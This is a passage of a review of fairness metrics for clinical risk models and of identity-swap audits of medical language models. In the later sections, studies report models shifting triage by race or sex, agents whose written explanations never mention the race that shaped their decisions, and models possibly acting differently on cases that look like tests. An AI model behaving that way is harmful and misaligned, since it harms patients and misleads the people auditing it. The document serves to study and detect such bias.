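The moral idea is that two people with the same true condition should face the same risk of a mistake. The example meets this criterion, with a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups. Gao and colleagues describe its use in a study of rapid COVID-19 screening in emergency departments, where both kinds of error mattered. Unequal sensitivity could leave infected patients in some groups without adequate monitoring, and unequal false positive rates could subject healthy patients in other groups to more unnecessary tests. When a flag leads to something patients want to avoid, such as quarantine or involuntary commitment, the false positive rate deserves the most attention.

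A perfect model satisfies equalized odds, although it would fail demographic parity. Hardt and colleagues also argue that equalized odds gives developers a reason to collect better data on other groups, because a model that works well only in the majority group cannot satisfy the condition without losing accuracy there.

Both metrics count every case equally. If the model detects mostly advanced cancers in group A and mostly early ones in group B, its sensitivity can be 80% in both groups even though the patients it misses have very different prognoses.

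### What a flag means

Predictive parity requires the same positive predictive value in each group:

P(has the condition | flag, A) = P(has the condition | flag, B)

This formula reverses the order of the one for equal opportunity. It starts from the flag, which the clinician sees, instead of the disease, which the clinician doesn't yet know about. The moral idea is that a flag should be equally strong evidence of disease in every group, so that a clinician has no reason to treat one group's flags differently.

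Comparing positive predictive value between groups suits decisions in which a flag leads directly to something costly or risky. Gao and colleagues cite a study that used it to evaluate a model predicting readmission to hospital within 30 days. If flags are less often correct for elderly patients, a larger share of the elderly patients flagged will go through unnecessary interventions and worry. A low positive predictive value can also harm patients who are ill. In group B, 90 of the 170 flags are false alarms, and a clinician who notices this may start to ignore all flags for that group, including the 80 correct ones.

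But predictive parity concerns only flagged patients. A model could match group A's 67% by flagging 15 patients in group B, 10 of whom had the condition. It would miss the other 90 patients in group B who had it.

### Why the conditions conflict

When prevalence differs between groups, a model cannot satisfy both equalized odds and predictive parity unless it makes no false positive errors.

Write *p* for prevalence, PPV for positive predictive value, TPR for sensitivity (the true positive rate) and FPR for the false positive rate. In a group of *N* patients, the model produces TPR × *p* × *N* true positives and FPR × (1 − *p*) × *N* false positives. The ratio of false to true positives among flagged patients is also (1 − PPV)/PPV, so:

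(1 − PPV)/PPV = [FPR × (1 − *p*)] / [TPR × *p*]

Rearranging gives:

FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

For group A this is 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.10, and for group B it is 0.111 × 1.125 × 0.8 = 0.10. Because the prevalence term is more than twice as large in group A, two groups with equal sensitivity cannot also have both the same PPV and the same false positive rate. For example, raising group B's PPV to 67% to match group A's, while keeping its sensitivity at 80%, would require a false positive rate of 4.4%, less than half of group A's.

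A developer usually cannot lower the false positive rate without making another measure worse. Raising the threshold in group B would reduce false alarms but also increase missed cases. If this raised PPV to 67% and lowered sensitivity to 60%, false positives would fall from 90 to 30 and missed cases would rise from 20 to 40. Whether this is an improvement depends on how harmful a missed case is compared with a false alarm, which the identity does not include.

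Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived this identity to settle a dispute about COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS classed Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as White defendants. The score's developer replied that it satisfied predictive parity. Both claims were correct, because 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants in the data from Broward County, Florida, reoffended, so a score with equal PPV had to have unequal error rates.

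Chouldechova's result applies to a single threshold. If prevalence differs between two groups and PPV is the same in both, the false positive rate and the false negative rate (100% minus sensitivity) cannot both be the same. Two exceptions follow from the identity. One is a model that makes no false positive errors. Its PPV is 100% in both groups, and its sensitivity can also be the same in both, even if it misses some cases. The other is a useless model that never detects a case.

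A related theorem covers the risk estimates themselves. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: among patients in either group who receive a given estimate, the share with the condition equals that estimate.
- Balance for the positive class: patients who have the condition receive the same average estimate in both groups.
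- Balance for the negative class: patients who do not have the condition receive the same average estimate in both groups.

They proved that all three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal prevalence. The reasoning needs only one equation. Let *x*₁ be the average estimate for patients with the condition and *x*₀ the average for patients without it. In a calibrated group, the average estimate over everyone equals the prevalence:

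*p* × *x*₁ + (1 − *p*) × *x*₀ = *p*

Solving for *x*₀ gives:

*x*₀ = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × (1 − *x*₁)

If the average risk estimate for patients with the condition is 60% in both groups, the average for patients without it must be 10% in group A and 4.4% in group B. Those two averages can be equal only if the condition is equally prevalent in both groups, or if every patient with the condition gets an estimate of 100%, in which case every patient without it gets 0% and the prediction is perfect.

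If prevalence is equal, a model can meet all three conditions, but it may not, because it can still predict better in one group. Giving everyone the prevalence as their risk estimate would meet all three, but would not show who is at higher risk. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a model can come close to meeting all three only if its predictions are close to perfect or prevalence is close to equal. The size of the conflict therefore depends on the disease. For example, if prevalence were 11% in group A and 10% in group B, the same sensitivity and false positive rate would give PPVs of 50% and 47%, a difference few clinicians would notice.

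The theorem applies to any method of estimating risk, including a doctor's judgment. Paulus and Kent argue that if fair decisions are possible at all, even they will violate some of these conditions when prevalence differs between groups. A violation is therefore weak evidence of unfairness until its cause is known.

### Equal treatment at the threshold, unequal errors

Because of this conflict, developers have to choose, and a numerical example best shows the case for preferring calibration. Suppose a different model sorts the same 2,000 patients into two levels of risk, 4% and 44%, and is perfectly calibrated in both groups. The threshold is 10% for everyone.

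| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with an estimate of 4% | 600 (24 have the condition) | 850 (34 have the condition) |
| Patients with an estimate of 44% | 400 (176 have the condition) | 150 (66 have the condition) |
| Sensitivity | 88% | 66% |
| False positive rate | 28% | 9% |
| Positive predictive value | 44% | 44% |

Patients with the same risk get the same decision regardless of group, yet sensitivity differs by 22 points between groups. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) calls this problem infra-marginality. Whether a model applies the same standard to everyone depends on its decisions for people at the margin, whose risk is near the threshold. Error rates also depend on how many people have risks far above or below the threshold, and that number can differ between groups for reasons unrelated to the decision rule.

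Equalizing sensitivity here would mean finding 22 more cases in group B. These cases are among the 850 patients with a 4% risk, and the model does not distinguish them from the rest. The developer would have to flag about 550 of these patients at random to find 22 cases. If a flag led to a biopsy, about 528 people in group B would have an unnecessary one, at a level of risk where nobody in group A has a biopsy.

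*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) makes a similar point with weather forecasts. A year in advance, a forecaster gives each of ten days an 80% chance of rain in one city and a 20% chance in another. It then rains on eight of the days in the first city and two in the second. The forecasts match the share of rainy days in each city, but the first city's dry days were given an 80% chance of rain and the second city's only 20%. Nobody could have known a year ahead which days would be dry, so this difference is not evidence of prejudice against the first city.

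The argument is weaker for patients because a medical model can often be improved much more than a year-ahead forecast. The model may miss the 34 cases among group B's low-risk patients only because the developer left out a useful test or used inputs that work better in group A. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* itself notes that the choice of inputs and outcome fully determines the distribution of risk, although available data often limit that choice. A gap in sensitivity is therefore a good reason to look for better inputs, but not to flag hundreds of people whose estimated risk does not justify a biopsy.

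### Comparing rankings

The groups' AUROCs in this example are 0.80 and 0.78, so the model separates ill patients from healthy ones about equally well in each. This is only one aspect of how well it works in the two groups. AUROC parity, which compares this ability between groups, needs no threshold, and a difference in prevalence alone does not create a gap. Matos and colleagues describe a study of Epic's deterioration index, a commercial score that warns of worsening illness in hospital patients. Researchers divided each group's AUROC by that of a reference group. The ratio was above 1 for most groups and 0.93 for patients whose ethnicity was unknown.

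Comparing AUROC between groups cannot detect miscalibration, because AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients. That is why dividing every ADNEX estimate by 100 left its AUROC unchanged. If we halved every estimate in group B, so that 44% became 22% and 4% became 2%, neither group's AUROC would change. But at a threshold of 30%, the model would now flag 400 patients in group A and none in group B.

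Even without a threshold, the same error matters when patients from both groups are ranked on one list. Each group's AUROC misses it because it compares patients only with others in their own group. After the halving, a random patient with the condition from group B would rank above a random patient without it from group A 48% of the time. A random patient with the condition from group A would rank above one without it from group B 99% of the time. Researchers have proposed a cross-group AUROC for such comparisons, but Matos and colleagues advise against using it until it has been better validated for clinical models.

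### Comparing risk estimates

Calibration-in-the-large, the simplest check of the estimates, compares a group's average estimate with the share of the group that has the condition. After the halving, group B has an average estimate of 5% and a prevalence of 10%, so its estimates are clearly too low on average.

However, errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose the model gives group B's low-risk patients an estimate of 7% instead of 4%, and its high-risk patients 27% instead of 44%. The average estimate is (850 × 7% + 150 × 27%)/1,000 = 10%, which equals the prevalence, so calibration-in-the-large is perfect. But a surgeon who operates only when the estimated risk is at least 30% would not operate on any of the patients whose true risk is 44%.

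A calibration curve shows such errors. Researchers sort patients by estimated risk and plot the observed frequency of the condition against the estimate, with a separate curve for each group. Perfect calibration gives a diagonal line. Group B's curve would pass below the diagonal at 7%, where the model overestimates risk, and above it at 27%, where it underestimates risk. Clinicians can then see whether the errors occur near the thresholds they use. US guidelines on heart disease, for example, recommend action at 10-year risks of 7.5% and 20%, so an error near one of those values is more likely to change treatment than the same error at 60%.

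Chakradeo and colleagues describe a difference in calibration in the Framingham Offspring Risk Score, which estimates the risk of type 2 diabetes. The score tended to underestimate risk in Black people and overestimate it in White people. With the same threshold for everyone, Black patients would have needed a higher true risk than White patients to qualify for preventive care.

Researchers who want a single number often use the expected calibration error, or ECE. They divide patients into bins by estimated risk, measure the gap in each bin and average the gaps, weighting each by its number of patients:

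ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ/*n*) × |observed frequencyₖ − average estimateₖ|

Here *n*ₖ is the number of patients in bin *k* and *n* is the total. With one bin for each of group B's two risk levels, the ECE is 0.85 × 3 + 0.15 × 17 = 5.1 percentage points. If both levels fall in the same bin, the ECE is zero. Only the bins differ between the two calculations, so comparing ECEs between groups or studies means little unless the bins are the same.

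ECE also discards the direction of the error, because the formula uses absolute values. If a model overestimates risk by five percentage points for everyone in group A and underestimates it by five points for everyone in group B, both groups have an ECE of five points. Comparing the two ECEs would show no disparity, even if these errors lead to overtreatment in group A and undertreatment in group B. Chance differences in small bins also push ECE upward, so a model can look worse calibrated for a small group than for a large one when it is not.

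### Calibration inside the groups

Even a model that is calibrated in each group can disadvantage some patients. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues point out that a model can be perfectly calibrated in a group while giving every member the group's average risk. In group B, everyone would receive an estimate of 10%, which would be correct for the group as a whole but far too low for the 150 patients whose risk is 44%. A developer who focused only on predicting well for group A might produce such a model.

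Their remedy, multicalibration, requires approximate calibration in a large collection of subgroups, which can overlap and need not involve race or sex. The collection might contain every subgroup defined by up to four recorded attributes, such as "women over 70 with diabetes who live in a rural area". If group B's 150 high-risk patients share such a combination, the model can no longer assign them a risk of 10%.

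The training method searches the collection for a subgroup in which patients with similar estimates have the condition noticeably more or less often than estimated. It shifts those estimates toward the observed frequency and repeats the search until no gap exceeds a chosen tolerance. The process ends because each correction moves the estimates closer to the true risks. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that developers can correct any existing model this way without making it less accurate overall, as measured by the squared distance from the true risks. By contrast, forcing error rates to be equal often reduces accuracy.

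Multicalibration protects only subgroups that the recorded data can identify and that contain enough patients. Covering many more subgroups requires only modestly more data, but covering much smaller ones requires far more. The method also treats the labels as correct, so it cannot make up for missed diagnoses. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues designed it to prevent unfairness that arises during training, not unfairness already in the data.

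### Which metrics to use

In a review published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in May 2026, Matos and colleagues assessed each fairness metric they found for clinical use. They searched five databases for work published from 2014 to 2024, screened 820 records and included 42 studies, of which 20 came from AI research, 14 from biomedicine and eight from applied ethics. Of the 63 metrics in these studies, researchers had explicitly defined only 19 for health care, and only one measured clinical utility, meaning whether using the model leads to better decisions. Sixty-one of the metrics compared groups, and the other two compared similar individuals.

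Matos and colleagues arrange the metrics in a decision tree with three questions:

1. Are the patterns in the recorded outcomes acceptable as a reference? If so, developers can compare performance against the labels, as 48 of the 63 metrics do. If the labels may reflect unequal access to care, the other 15, which include demographic parity, are more appropriate because they do not use labels.
2. Does the assessment concern estimated probabilities or decisions at a threshold?
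3. For metrics that use labels, which aspect of performance matters? With probabilities, the options are ranking, calibration or a combination of the two. With decisions, they are a single error rate or predictive value, a summary such as accuracy, or clinical utility.

For a prostate biopsy model, a developer could accept the biopsy results as labels and then compare calibration between groups, because doctors and patients discuss the size of the risk. If a model was trained on costs, the developer should not accept those labels, because measuring sensitivity or calibration against cost would build the same error into the comparison.

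The tree is less helpful when the labels are doubtful. Matos and colleagues endorse demographic parity only if risk does not differ between groups, and a developer who distrusts the labels cannot use them to check that condition. The developer still needs outside evidence, such as the population surveys in the depression study.

The review sorts metrics into three levels of guidance. The table shows its verdicts on the main ones.

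| Guidance | Metric | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended if | Conditional statistical parity | The legitimate factor should not interact with the sensitive attribute |
| Recommended if | AUROC parity | Report it with a comparison of calibration |
| Recommended if | Subgroup net benefit | There is a clear rationale based on clinical utility |
| Use with caution | Demographic parity | Risk does not differ between groups, and the share flagged matters |
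| Use with caution | Equal opportunity; equal false positive rates | Report both together |
| Use with caution | Predictive parity; equal negative predictive values | Report both together |
| Use with caution | Calibration-in-the-large; ECE parity | Add a calibration curve for each group and a measure of ranking |
| Inadvisable | Equalized odds as a single metric | No clear way to combine its two parts |
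| Inadvisable | Equal accuracy; equal F1 score | A flawed model can score better than a sound one |

(Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged patients who do not have the condition. Net benefit weighs true positives against false positives.)

The rejection of accuracy and F1 rests partly on work by Van Calster and colleagues, who assessed 32 performance measures against two standards. The first is that a measure be proper, meaning that its expected score is best when the model gives the correct probabilities. The second is that it either be purely statistical or correctly account for the consequences of errors. Seventeen measures met both standards, and F1 was the only one that met neither. The first example shows an obvious flaw in accuracy. The real model's accuracy is 88% in group A and 89% in group B, but a model that never flagged anyone would score 80% and 90%, and so appear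 better than the real model in group B.

F1 combines sensitivity and PPV into one score. It is 0.73 in group A and 0.59 in group B, even though patients in both groups face identical error rates.

The review recommends only three metrics, and researchers have mostly used others. Of the 20 models built on health records that Chen and colleagues reviewed in 2024, 12 had a fairness assessment. Nine of these used metrics based on error rates, and only one used a metric based on calibration. Error rates are easy to calculate, but they depend on a threshold, and researchers do not always choose one that a clinician would use. Matos and colleagues describe a study of intensive care in which false positive rates were higher for older patients, Black patients and women, among others. The researchers had set the threshold at 50% for demonstration, and the gaps could be larger or smaller at another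 threshold.

Matos and colleagues object to using equalized odds, one of the best-known fairness conditions, as a single metric. The condition itself is clear, as it requires groups to have equal sensitivity and equal false positive rates. But when the rates differ, researchers have to combine two gaps into one number, and there is no agreed way to do it. One common version, the average odds difference, is the mean of the two gaps. If sensitivity is 20 points lower in group B and the false positive rate is 20 points higher, the average is zero, which indicates perfect fairness even though the model is worse for group B in both respects.

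Averaging the absolute sizes of the gaps avoids this cancellation but hides which error is more common. Reporting sensitivity and the false positive rate separately keeps that information and gives a clue to the cause. If both rates are lower in one group, as they were for pulse oximeters in patients with darker skin, a different threshold for that group could correct part of the gap. If sensitivity is lower and the false positive rate is higher, the model is worse at telling ill patients from healthy ones in that group, and changing the threshold cannot fix that.

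## How is bias tested by changing only the patient's identity?

Group metrics compare different people, so a gap between groups may come from the model, the labels or a real difference in health. A second approach is to take one patient at a time and check how the model would treat a very similar person, or the same person with a different identity.

### Two definitions and their obstacles

Individual fairness requires that similar patients receive similar care. In its usual mathematical form, the outputs for two patients may differ by no more than the distance *d* between them:

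|estimate for patient 1 − estimate for patient 2| ≤ *d*(patient 1, patient 2)

The function *d* is meant to measure how much two patients differ in ways that matter for the decision. If *d* is 0.02 for two men with chest pain, their estimated risks must differ by no more than two percentage points.

Choosing *d* is difficult. Suppose a man and a woman waiting for a liver transplant have the same test results, including creatinine, which can understate kidney disease in women. She could be given higher priority if *d* were based on actual kidney function, but not if it were based on the test results. Matos and colleagues propose that patients, clinicians and policymakers agree on a measure of similarity. They also say individual metrics are difficult and sometimes controversial to apply, and cite a review that found only six uses of them in health care.

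Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, requires that a decision stay the same had the patient belonged to another group:

decision for this patient = decision for this patient, had they belonged to group B

The difficulty is defining "this patient" on the right-hand side. Suppose she is a 55-year-old Black woman with high blood pressure who went ten years without insurance. If she had been White, she might have grown up in another neighborhood, had insurance and started treatment earlier. If researchers hold her history fixed and change only her race, they leave out most of the ways race has affected her health. If they let her history change too, they have to estimate a history that never happened, and they can't check that estimate against data.

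Identity-swap tests change a few words about the patient's identity and keep the rest of the description, including the medical history, the same. This makes them easy to run but limits what they can detect.

### How to run an identity-swap test

Researchers mostly use these tests on large language models, which read a written case and write an answer. The test needs no label, because it compares the model's answers to two versions of the same case. The test has four steps.

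Researchers write a case or assemble one from a real record. The case must require the model to make a judgment. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) first tried cases that included the patient's own pain score. The four models they tested copied that score in 61% to 100% of answers, and a copied score can't reveal bias in assessing pain. Young and Matthews then replaced the score with a description of the patient's behavior.

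Researchers vary one descriptor of the patient. For example, they change "a 47-year-old male" to "a 47-year-old Black male", or change the patient's name. Some studies compare two identities with each other, while others compare each identity with a neutral version. Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026) did the latter in *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, giving each of 100 cases 33 different descriptors.

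When a name signals the patient's identity, the result can depend on which name is chosen. In the pain audit, a small Google model called Gemma 3 seemed to rate every other group's pain slightly higher than White men's. Young and Matthews had used two White male names, Greg Baker and Todd Walsh. The other patients' ratings were 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker's on a 10-point scale, but only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh's. If the audit had used only one name per group, the model's response to the name Greg Baker could have been mistaken for an effect of race.

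A language model can give different answers to the same text. Researchers therefore run the unchanged case several times to measure the noise floor, which is how often the answer changes when the text stays the same. In the pain audit, one model changed its pain rating in 35% of these repeats.

**Compare the answers.** Emergency audits usually compare triage levels on the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent). They may also compare tests, scans, admissions and treatments. Two summaries are common:

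flip rate = pairs with different answers / all pairs

direction ratio = flips that make version A less urgent / flips that make version B less urgent

Random changes go in each direction about equally often, so they raise the flip rate but leave the direction ratio near 1. A ratio far from 1 is therefore much better evidence than a high flip rate that the model responds to identity.

### What audits of single models have found

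*Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a review of research published up to July 2024, found that 22 of 24 studies reported bias. Studies finding no bias are less likely to be published, according to the review. Most of the reviewed studies examined models that developers have since replaced.

In 2025 Mahmud Omar and colleagues ran a much larger test at the Icahn School of Medicine in New York. According to Mount Sinai's own account, *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), they gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, half real and half synthetic, with 32 patient backgrounds for each case. The models produced more than 1.7 million outputs. They sometimes changed the triage priority, tests, treatment or mental health evaluation even though the clinical details were identical. They recommended CT and MRI scans more often for high-income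 patients, and more often recommended no further testing for low-income patients.

According to the summary in a later paper, *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, all nine models more often directed patients labeled as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment. The paper reports that they recommended mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ subgroups six to seven times as often as for other groups, but Becker's Hospital Review's *Mount Sinai flags AI bias in clinical decision-making* gives the same figure as a comparison with what was clinically indicated. Only the second comparison would show how far the recommendations exceeded patients' needs.

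*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) shows how easily a flip rate can mislead. The audit used 9,346 pairs of cases built from the records of a Boston emergency department. The two cases in each pair differed only in the patient's gender and first name. The audit also included a "blind" version with name, age and gender removed.

| Model | Flip rate | Direction ratio (less urgent for the woman / for the man) | Flip rate with identity removed |
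|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 11.9% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 4.8% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | 13.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | 63.5% |

Nemotron's flip rate looks like the worst bias in the table. But once the identity is gone, the two versions of a case should read the same, and Nemotron still gave different answers to 63.5% of pairs. Most of its flips are therefore probably instability. (The researchers measured the noise floor directly only for Gemini, where 0.4% of answers changed on a second run.)

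Removing identity barely changed DeepSeek's flip rate but lowered its direction ratio from 2.15 to 1.00. With identity included, DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent in roughly 770 pairs and the man as less urgent in roughly 360, a net difference of about 4% of all pairs. Group metrics would not have revealed this difference. The shares of women and men placed in the two most urgent levels differed by 2.4 percentage points, within the five-point limit Young and Matthews set in advance, and a calibration check against hospital admissions also showed little difference between the sexes.

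Telling the models to ignore demographics had mixed results. It brought Gemini's direction ratio down to 1.10 and left DeepSeek's at 2.12. It also roughly tripled or quadrupled the flip rate in two models, to 34.3% in Mistral and 38.1% in GPT-4.1-Nano.

The pain audit, which Young and Matthews ran in November 2026, found much less bias. They tested 17 models in 24 configurations, using six cases of their own and, for most configurations, another 50 written by a clinician. The patient was described as Black, White, Hispanic or Asian, and as a man or a woman. None of the 1,386 comparisons with a White man remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, although studies of human clinicians have repeatedly found that they give minority patients less pain treatment. On the 50 clinician-written cases, the data ruled out differences in rated pain larger than about a quarter of a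 point. The results for whether the model would offer an opioid were less precise, ruling out only differences above about 16 percentage points.

Six differences within individual models remained significant under a less strict correction. In all six, the model gave Black patients a higher pain rating or more opioids than White men. Answers varied far more between models than between patient identities. One model gave the White man the high opioid dose in 6% of its answers, while another did so in 93%. The three proprietary models were smaller, cheaper versions, so the result may not apply to their developers' strongest systems.

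The biases these audits find in medical language models vary with the model, the patient attribute and the decision. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models and found that one of them, Qwen, recommended transfers more often for uninsured patients and rated women as needing less pain medication.

### When models work as a team

Some developers combine several language models into a team, hoping that discussion will correct each model's mistakes. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, tested whether discussion could also correct bias, using 120 real emergency cases and models from five families: Qwen3, Mistral, MedGemma, Phi-4 and Llama.

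Each team had five agents, all copies of the same model. The agents first answered separately, then revised their answers over two rounds after reading answers from other agents. Finally, the model read the five revised answers and made the team's decision. The researchers compared four team structures, which determined whose answers each agent read. In a shared pool, each agent read everyone else's answers. In a ring, each agent read its two neighbors' answers, and in a chain, each read only those of the agent before it. In the fourth structure, a central agent read the other four agents' answers, and those four read only the central agent's.

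Each reading is the median of the five agents' answers before any discussion. Changing "White" to "Black" changed the triage level in 6.2% to 10.6% of readings, depending on the model. Across all five models, the Black version was rated more urgent in 462 readings and less urgent in 112. Some of these changes must be chance, but the paper doesn't report how often the level changes when the same case is rerun. If chance raises and lowers urgency equally often, at least 350 of the 7,200 readings (4.9%) reflect the change of race.

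Discussion did not remove the difference. The researchers ran each of the 20 combinations of model and structure three times. The team's final decision was more urgent on average for the Black version in 57 of the 60 runs and equal in the other three. The average gap was small, between 0.019 and 0.069 of a triage level, equivalent to moving about two to eight of the 120 patients up one level. All 60 runs used the same 120 cases, so their agreement shows that the pattern holds across models and structures but is weaker evidence that it holds for other patients.

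No structure was reliably fairer than the rest. The gap was largest in the chain for Qwen3 and Llama, in the shared pool for Mistral, in the ring for MedGemma and in the centralized team for Phi-4. Hispanic and Asian versions received more urgent triage than White ones in nearly every combination of model and structure.

Accuracy was almost the same for both races. In the 60 cases with a recorded triage level, the average error for the Black and White versions never differed by more than 0.044 of a level. But similar accuracy can hide differences in how a model triages the two versions. Suppose staff put one patient at level 2 and another at level 3, and a model puts the White version of both at level 3 and the Black version of both at level 2. Each version then has one correct answer and one error of a single level, so accuracy is equal even though both patients get more urgent triage when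 the case describes them as Black.

### Why late fixes failed and pooling worked

The researchers tried to correct the bias at the final step by either adding an instruction to ignore race or using a case description that did not mention it. Neither method changed the gap by more than about 0.02 of a level, and some gaps grew.

In one case, a 47-year-old man with a history of sudden cardiac arrest had a fever two days after a procedure. When the case described him as White, all five Qwen3 agents chose level 3. When it described him as Black, three chose level 2 and two chose level 3. After reading the other agents' answers, those two switched to level 2, which widened the gap between the versions. The final step therefore received five 3s for the White version and five 2s for the Black version. Hiding the patient's race at that point could not help, because race had already changed the answers.

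Reading the agents' explanations would not have exposed the problem either. In another set of runs, Qwen3 and Mistral agents had to give reasons for their answers. The final triage level differed between the Black and White versions in 62 of 720 pairs, and none of the 1,983 explanations behind those decisions mentioned race. Wang, Wang and Yang call it "disparity laundering" when each version's record looks reasonable alone and the difference appears only when someone compares the two.

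Warning every agent about stereotypes from the start widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations. For Phi-4, it more than doubled, from 0.033 to 0.078 of a level. The paper does not establish why. If the models already favored the Black version, a warning about discrimination may have made them favor it more.

The team could reduce the difference when each of its five agents read a different version of the patient (White, Black, Hispanic, Asian or race-free). The agents then discussed the case as before. In the shared pool, the gap after discussion between the agents that saw the Black and White versions was 67% to 94% smaller than the gap in the ordinary team's decisions. In the chain, where the agents never pooled their five views, the gap persisted in two models and widened in three.

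These percentages measure disagreement among the agents in the team, while the original gap was between two final decisions. The mixed team makes only one decision per case, and the patient's actual race cannot affect it because the team always reads the same five versions. The simpler method of giving every agent the race-free text also eliminated the gap, with about the same accuracy. Wang, Wang and Yang argue that mixing versions could still help when other details in a record hint at race, but they did not test this.

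### What the test cannot show

A swap test changes only the word for a patient's identity, but real patients' records also differ in their medications, insurance, missed appointments and the language clinicians use about them. The test would not detect the error in pulse oximeters, for example, because both versions of the case would contain the same falsely reassuring reading. A model could give the same answer to both versions of every case and still miss more illness in patients with dark skin.

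The choice of cue also affects the result. Young and Matthews cite a study of 14.8 million prompts in which different cues for the same group, such as a name or an explicit label, produced only partly overlapping changes. They also cite a triage audit in which psychiatric history, homelessness and substance use led to harmful changes in priority but race, language and insurance did not, so a test limited to race would have missed these harmful changes.

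A difference between the two answers does not show which one is right, and sometimes the answer should change. A model that estimates a higher risk of Parkinson's disease for a man than for an otherwise identical woman would fail a strict swap test, even though the difference in risk is real. In emergency triage, the word "Black" gives no comparable clinical reason to change the urgency level, so if the two answers differ, at least one must be wrong, but the test does not show which.

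Comparing the model's answers with past triage decisions only partly helps, because staff make errors too. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (Zhang, 2026) cites a study of more than five million emergency visits in which staff assigned the wrong level in about a third of high-urgency cases. Black men were 41% more likely than White women to get a level that was not urgent enough. If staff underestimated the urgency of some Black patients' cases, a model that assigns them more urgent levels may be closer to what they needed. Confirming this would require data on what happened to those patients afterward.

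A model may also respond differently when a case looks like a test. A short case that states the patient's race in its first line resembles many published audits, and developers train models to be careful with such labels. Young and Matthews suggest that this training could explain the small shift toward Black patients in their pain audit, though they did not test the idea. The shift was somewhat weaker when only a name indicated race, which fits their explanation. But in DeepSeek, the pain rating for Black men rose by about the same amount with names as with labels, so the explicit label may not be the only cause. A good result on an obvious test is weak evidence of how a model will handle long, messy hospital notes. *EQUITRIAGE* has a similar limit, because its written cases leave out much of what a triage nurse sees, such as how the patient looks, breathes and walks.

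### Why more urgent triage is not simply a benefit

In *Disparity Laundering*, the Black version of a patient usually got the more urgent level. That could save time for someone whose illness is more serious than it looks. For someone who is less ill, it can lead to unnecessary tests, a needless admission and complications from both. Omar's results included invasive procedures and mental health assessments, which few people would want more of just because of a label.

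Triage also determines who waits. If two men arrive with the same fever and only one bed is free, the man at level 2 gets it before the man at level 3. If a model set those levels by race, the man at level 3 waits for a reason unrelated to his health. If the bias ran in the other direction, the Black patient would wait instead.

The shift could correct for staff who underestimate how ill Black patients are only if it reached the patients those staff underestimate. The models probably moved cases that were already close to the boundary between two levels, and Wang, Wang and Yang found no evidence that either group received more appropriate care.

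## When does a measured difference between groups show unfairness?

Suppose a hospital measures a model's sensitivity at 80% in one group and 65% in another. If each group had 20 patients with the condition, the model found 16 cases in the first and 13 in the second. A model whose true sensitivity was 80% in both groups would produce a gap at least this large about a third of the time. The 95% confidence interval for 16 out of 20 runs from about 58% to 92%, so the first group's true sensitivity could also be 65%.

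### How many patients a comparison needs

The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on the number of patients who have the condition, as Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, a test of fairness audits on synthetic data, point out. If prevalence is 10%, a group of 200 patients supplies only 20 cases. For reasonably large samples:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(*s* × (1 − *s*)/*n*)

Here *s* is the sensitivity and *n* is the number of cases. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap between sensitivities of 80% and 70%, researchers need about 290 cases in each group, or about 2,900 patients per group at a prevalence of 10%. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) explains how to plan such comparisons when the groups differ in size.

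Bootstrapping can estimate a confidence interval when there is no simple formula for one. Researchers draw patients at random from the test data, putting each one back before the next draw, until the new sample is as large as the original. They recalculate the measure, repeat the process thousands of times and use the range of the middle 95% of results as the interval. The method works poorly in tiny groups. If a group has six cases and the model finds all six, every new sample gives a sensitivity of 100%, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. The Wilson formula, which works better for small samples, gives an interval of 61% to 100%. Matos and colleagues found that researchers rarely report any confidence interval with a fairness metric.

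Small samples can also make an unfair model look fair. *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments* (Watson, Malik and colleagues, 2026) warns that finding no significant difference does not prove that performance is equal. It recommends equivalence testing, in which researchers decide in advance how large a gap would be acceptable and conclude that performance is equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies within that margin.

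In most of the calculations, the groups counted as equivalent if the disadvantaged group's sensitivity divided by the other group's was between 0.80 and 1.25. The table shows roughly how many patients researchers would need for an 80% chance of confirming equivalence if sensitivity were truly 75% in both groups.

| Share of patients in the disadvantaged group | Prevalence | Patients needed in total |
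|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 900 |
| 25% | 25% | 1,200 |
| 10% | 25% | 2,600 |
| 25% | 10% | 3,100 |
| 25% | 1% | 30,700 |

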